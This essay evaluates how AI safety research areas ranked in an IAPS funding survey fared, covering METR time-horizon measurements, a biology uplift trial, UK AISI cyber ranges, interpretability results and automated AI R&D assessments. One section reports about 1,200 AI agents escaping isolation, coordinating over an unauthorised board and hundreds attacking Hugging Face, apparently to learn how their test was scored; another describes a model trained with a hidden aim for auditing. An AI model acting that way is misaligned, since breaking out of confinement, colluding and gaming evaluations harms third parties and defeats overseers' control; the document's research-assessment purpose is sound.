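The Cooperative AI Foundation publishes a list of individual grants and their outputs, although it cautions that recent outputs may be missing. It funds research on cooperation, which overlaps with the multi-agent topics that ranked highly in the IAPS survey. The list would save an evaluator much of the searching that Sempere had to do, but it covers only one field, so the evaluator could not tell from it whether the money would have achieved more in another.

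Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to an earlier call run by the Future of Life Institute. When it reviewed the results after a year and a half, it found success "somewhat difficult to assess" because its main aim had been to help the field grow.

### Forecasting whether a research agenda will succeed

Public forecasts about AI rarely help with funding decisions. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere gives examples of less useful questions from a forecasting tournament, such as how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030. He suggests more useful ones: whether a particular safety agenda will succeed, whether funded organisations will receive money again, and how Open Philanthropy will later evaluate its own AI safety grants. But he concedes that these might be worse as forecasting questions.

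Research progress is hard to forecast mostly because it is hard to define. Forecasters can count papers, but two of them may disagree about whether an interpretability agenda has succeeded even when they know all the facts. Renewed funding is easy to check, but it measures the funder's opinion again. As a partial remedy, Sempere describes asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers into an index. For interpretability, the questions might be whether a developer uses a method in a published safety test, whether an independent team reproduces the main result, and whether the method finds a planted fault that other methods miss. This takes more work, and forecasters may find near-identical questions dull.

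FutureSearch forecast what AI safety grantees would achieve with and without a donation, which shows that it is possible to write checkable questions about them. But each grantee either gets the donation or does not, so the results will not directly test the estimated effect of the money. A funder could test it by allocating grants by lottery, then comparing the forecasts for winners and losers with what they achieved.

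## What has happened in the areas the survey ranked

The survey's two-year period is almost over, and enough has happened to see how some areas have fared. Each case below gets one verdict on importance, meaning whether the area proved important for preventing severe harm, and another on return, meaning whether extra money advanced it. The verdicts are separate because there may be evidence that an area was important but none that extra money advanced it.

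| Sub-area | Rank | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 1 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| CBRN evaluations | 2 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| Cyber evaluations | 5 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |
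| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |
| Automated AI R&D evaluations | None | Too few to score | Too few to score |

Funders do not seem to have published how much they spent on each of these areas. Some donors' names are public, often without the amounts they gave.

### Forecasting what new models can do

The survey's top-ranked area was forecasting AI abilities. The best-known recent work on this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed judging models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

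METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

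Here t is the time a person needs for a task, and b measures how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster.

METR's original trend, based on models released since 2019, had the horizon doubling about every seven months. Later models provide a rough test of forecasts based on that trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour, so on the seven-month trend the best model a year later should have reached a little over three hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval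 for that estimate, 5 to 66 hours, is entirely above the forecast.

The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR can only find a model's limit using tasks that the model fails. If the horizon was one hour in February 2025, an interval of 5 to 66 hours a year later fits any doubling time from about two months (64-fold growth in a year) to about five months (about fivefold growth).

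METR (2026) had tried to avoid this problem in January by re-estimating 14 models on a larger set of tasks. But just over three months later, the best models had become too capable for those tasks, and on 8 May METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with them. In November it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

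Critics doubt that the horizon is a good guide to real work of any length. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer scores every task, that no task involves other agents, and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. METR accepts some of this, and has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents complete much shorter tasks in practice than METR's trend implies. He finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

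These events partly support the high importance rating. Abilities grew faster than the published trend, at least on tasks that a computer can score. A government or company that relied on the trend would have prepared too late. But the survey's importance statement is about reducing harm, and a forecast reduces harm only if somebody acts on it.

There is much less evidence on the return on funding. METR published its measure about two weeks after the survey closed, so the money behind it was spent before the respondents' two-year period had properly begun. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. O'Brien and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn as funders of Epoch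 AI, another group that forecasts AI capabilities, but give no amounts. Nobody can calculate a return without knowing how much was spent and what METR and Epoch would have done with less.

METR's work may not belong to the top-ranked area. Some of its tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems that O'Brien and colleagues list as example work for automated AI R&D evaluations. An assessor could therefore credit the time horizon to either the top-ranked area or one that has no score.

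### Biological evaluations

In the second-ranked area, CBRN evaluations, most tests consist of questions about dangerous biology or chemistry. Models now score higher than experts on some of these tests, but a high score does not show that a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) directly tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent assessors judged the results.

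Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

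This is weak evidence that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. With groups of this size, it had an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result only if the models raised the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 22 per cent. A smaller increase could still matter a lot if many people tried.

The trial is stronger evidence that good evaluations are important than that the danger is serious. Benchmark scores alone would have suggested that models could help beginners a lot, but the laboratory results were much less clear. A government that based its rules on benchmarks might restrict the wrong models, or relax when it should not. Whether better evaluations would prevent a catastrophe depends on what developers and governments do with them.

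The return on funding is harder to judge. The trial produced knowledge that question-and-answer tests could not, so funding can produce results in this area. But by the time the results appeared in February 2026, developers had released stronger models, and a funder who wants to know about those models has to pay for another trial. The AI Safety Fund's grants covered biosecurity, but its published total does not show what those grants achieved. Companies also run their own biological tests before they release models, and would have done so without any grant.

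### Cyber evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has produced some of the clearest results on cyberattacks. It builds ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In one range, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, starting with little access and ending with the theft of protected data.

The institute reported in March 2026 that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same limit on how much text it could process. Raising that limit tenfold increased the number of steps completed by up to 59 per cent, so a model's score depends partly on how much the tester spends. A month later the institute reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. This range, like METR's tasks, was therefore close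 to becoming too easy within weeks of the paper.

The ranges have no defenders who notice an intruder and respond, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. The results still support the respondents' high rating for importance, because a model that can carry out a long attack by itself is a different kind of threat from one that can only answer questions about hacking.

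The rise from 1.7 steps to 9.8 measures progress by the models, which would have happened even if nobody had built the range, so it is not evidence of the return on funding. Progress in the research area means better tests, such as ranges with active defenders, or earlier warnings that lead someone to fix a weakness. UK AISI has built better tests, but mostly with public money. The British government gave the institute's forerunner £100 million in 2023 for all of its work, more than ten times the sum in the survey's tractability statement. Its tests are evidence of what a well-funded state body with access to unreleased models can do, but not of what a foundation could have added with $10 million.

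### Agents acting together

All six multi-agent areas ranked highly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident seemed to prove the raters right. METR published an investigation of it on 26 August and lists it in *Featured Research*.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored rather than at stealing the answers.

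The incident is a strong example of why agents need testing in groups. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown how hundreds of them would share information and work together. The incident supports the view that these areas matter, although nobody has reported damage near the survey's threshold for severe harm.

The attack is only one event, however, and it falls under several of the survey's areas. Counting it as a success for multi-agent evaluations (7th), multi-agent security (8th) and emergent behaviour (11th) would count the same evidence three times. It is also a reason to work on much lower-ranked areas, such as access control and interface hardening (44th), because the agents escaped their isolation.

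The incident provides no evidence about the return on research funding. METR investigated after the attack, and its findings do not show that earlier research on groups of agents had predicted it, limited the damage or helped anyone stop it. An extra $10 million for such research in early 2025 might have made the attack less likely, or it might have made no difference. A serious incident could even count against past funding that was supposed to prevent it.

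### Feature and circuit analysis

Researchers in this area look inside a model for the parts that represent particular ideas (features) and the connections through which those parts produce an answer (circuits). The area ranked 60th, and its raters disagreed about it more than raters did about most areas in the survey. Only two sets of whole-number ratings fit its published average and variance for importance. The seven raters gave either three 5s, a 4, two 2s and a 1, or two 5s, three 4s and two 1s. In both cases, most raters thought the work important, two or three thought it was not, and none gave a neutral 3.

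Researchers in the field soon split in a similar way. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features. In March 2025, three weeks after the survey closed, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give these tools lower priority. The team had tried using them to detect harmful user requests, and a much simpler method had worked better.

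In the same month, Anthropic published more encouraging evidence about sparse autoencoders. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools they used. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams also used other methods, including searches of the training data, so the experiment does not show that they needed the autoencoders.

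Neither result settles how important the area is. A reliable way to read a model's aims would be extremely valuable, and the raters who gave the area a 5 presumably thought so, but researchers have not yet shown that they can build one. Google DeepMind's decision also concerned only one tool, and its researchers continued working on other kinds of interpretability.

The decision is more informative about return, because a well-equipped team tried a method on a practical problem and judged that its time was better spent elsewhere. That fits the raters' lukewarm tractability score of 3.17. But a negative result is also a product of research, and if this one led other groups to drop an unpromising method, it may have saved them more work than it took. Open Philanthropy marked practical uses of interpretability as a favourite in its 2025 call, so at least one large funder saw better prospects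 in part of this field than the survey's ranking suggests. The results of those grants would be more informative than one company team's choices.

### The area that nobody could rank

Automated AI R&D evaluations test whether a model can come up with research ideas, improve algorithms or advance AI by itself. The survey did not score this area, but by late 2026 it had become one of the most closely watched in AI safety, because AI that speeds up its own development would leave less time to check each new model.

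AI companies were already making safety claims that depended on such tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk from automated research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. The company's evidence included a survey of how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The same criticism applies to the IAPS averages that rest on three people's answers to a five-point question.

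METR also tried to express AI research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this measure, the "expenditure horizon", as the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. METR allowed each of six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. The two best improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, and the estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

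Those modest figures came from one narrow contest, and METR considers the cost of human work very uncertain. Still, unlike the survey's ratings, the measure links progress to spending.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released in November, gave a very different picture. It drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure highly uncertain.

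Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because staff had answered quickly and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

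METR says the true acceleration could be smaller, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Tests that METR published two weeks later add to this doubt. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined publicly available models, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Outsiders also cannot properly check the main finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

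The acceleration seems to have surprised even specialists. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If people who study this question full time misjudged it over a single year, more raters in early 2025 might not have scored the area accurately either.

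Of these cases, this one has the strongest evidence that it matters. Anthropic has promised stronger protection against theft, and monitoring of its internal AI development, by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in August that it did not believe it had reached that point. After reading the November report, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company probably had reached it. Whether the company has to act therefore depends directly on how well someone can measure the acceleration. A foundation that funded only ranked areas would have funded none of this work.

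The return on METR's budget is still uncertain. Donors paid for METR's staff, but the assessment was possible only because Anthropic opened its records, and another $10 million would not have bought that access. One IAPS respondent suggested that funders could help most in the top-ranked area by enabling independent researchers and academic laboratories to work with the most advanced models. If Anthropic or a regulator tightens safeguards because of the assessment, that would be evidence of a high return, though the return would be lower if they would have done so anyway.

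### Why these cases do not validate the scores

In areas that the respondents had placed near the top, abilities grew faster than expected, models learned to carry out long cyberattacks, and hundreds of agents attacked a company together. A supporter of the ranking could cite these events as evidence that the problems are real. They don't test the importance ratings, which were about the benefit of a full solution, because none of these areas has one in use.

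The tractability ratings are also untested, because nobody gave one group of areas an extra $10 million and withheld it from a similar group. Meanwhile, AI companies were investing billions of dollars in their models and running many of the same tests. Suppose an area has already received $100 million, companies spend another $200 million on it over two years, and a foundation adds $10 million. If returns are logarithmic, the foundation's grant accounts for only about 3 per cent of the progress in those two years. The area could advance rapidly and its high rating could look justified even if the grant achieved almost nothing.

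Hindsight also makes the ranking look more accurate. People remember the areas that produced a famous result or a frightening incident, and they can usually find some wherever they look. Suppose every area has a 30 per cent chance of a striking event within two years, whatever its rating. There would then be about an 87 per cent chance that at least three of the top 15 areas had one, and three examples are enough for a persuasive article about the experts' foresight. About 18 of the 61 lower-ranked areas would have one too, but a writer who wanted to praise the ranking would have little reason to mention them.

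Some kinds of research also get more publicity than others. A new evaluation produces a number that journalists can report, and an attack by AI agents makes headlines. Work on managing conflicts between different values, which ranked tenth, is more likely to advance through papers that few people outside the field read. A fair test would have to cover such little-known areas as thoroughly as the famous ones.

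The survey's tractability ratings cover only two years, so two areas with the same rating can differ greatly in what a grant is still worth five years later. METR's larger set of tasks and UK AISI's network range were both real advances in evaluation, but both came close to their limits within months. A respondent who gave evaluations a 5 for tractability could be right that $10 million would bring measurable progress, even if the funder would soon have to pay again to keep it. A proof about how neural networks learn may take longer to produce, but it remains valid when a company releases a better model.
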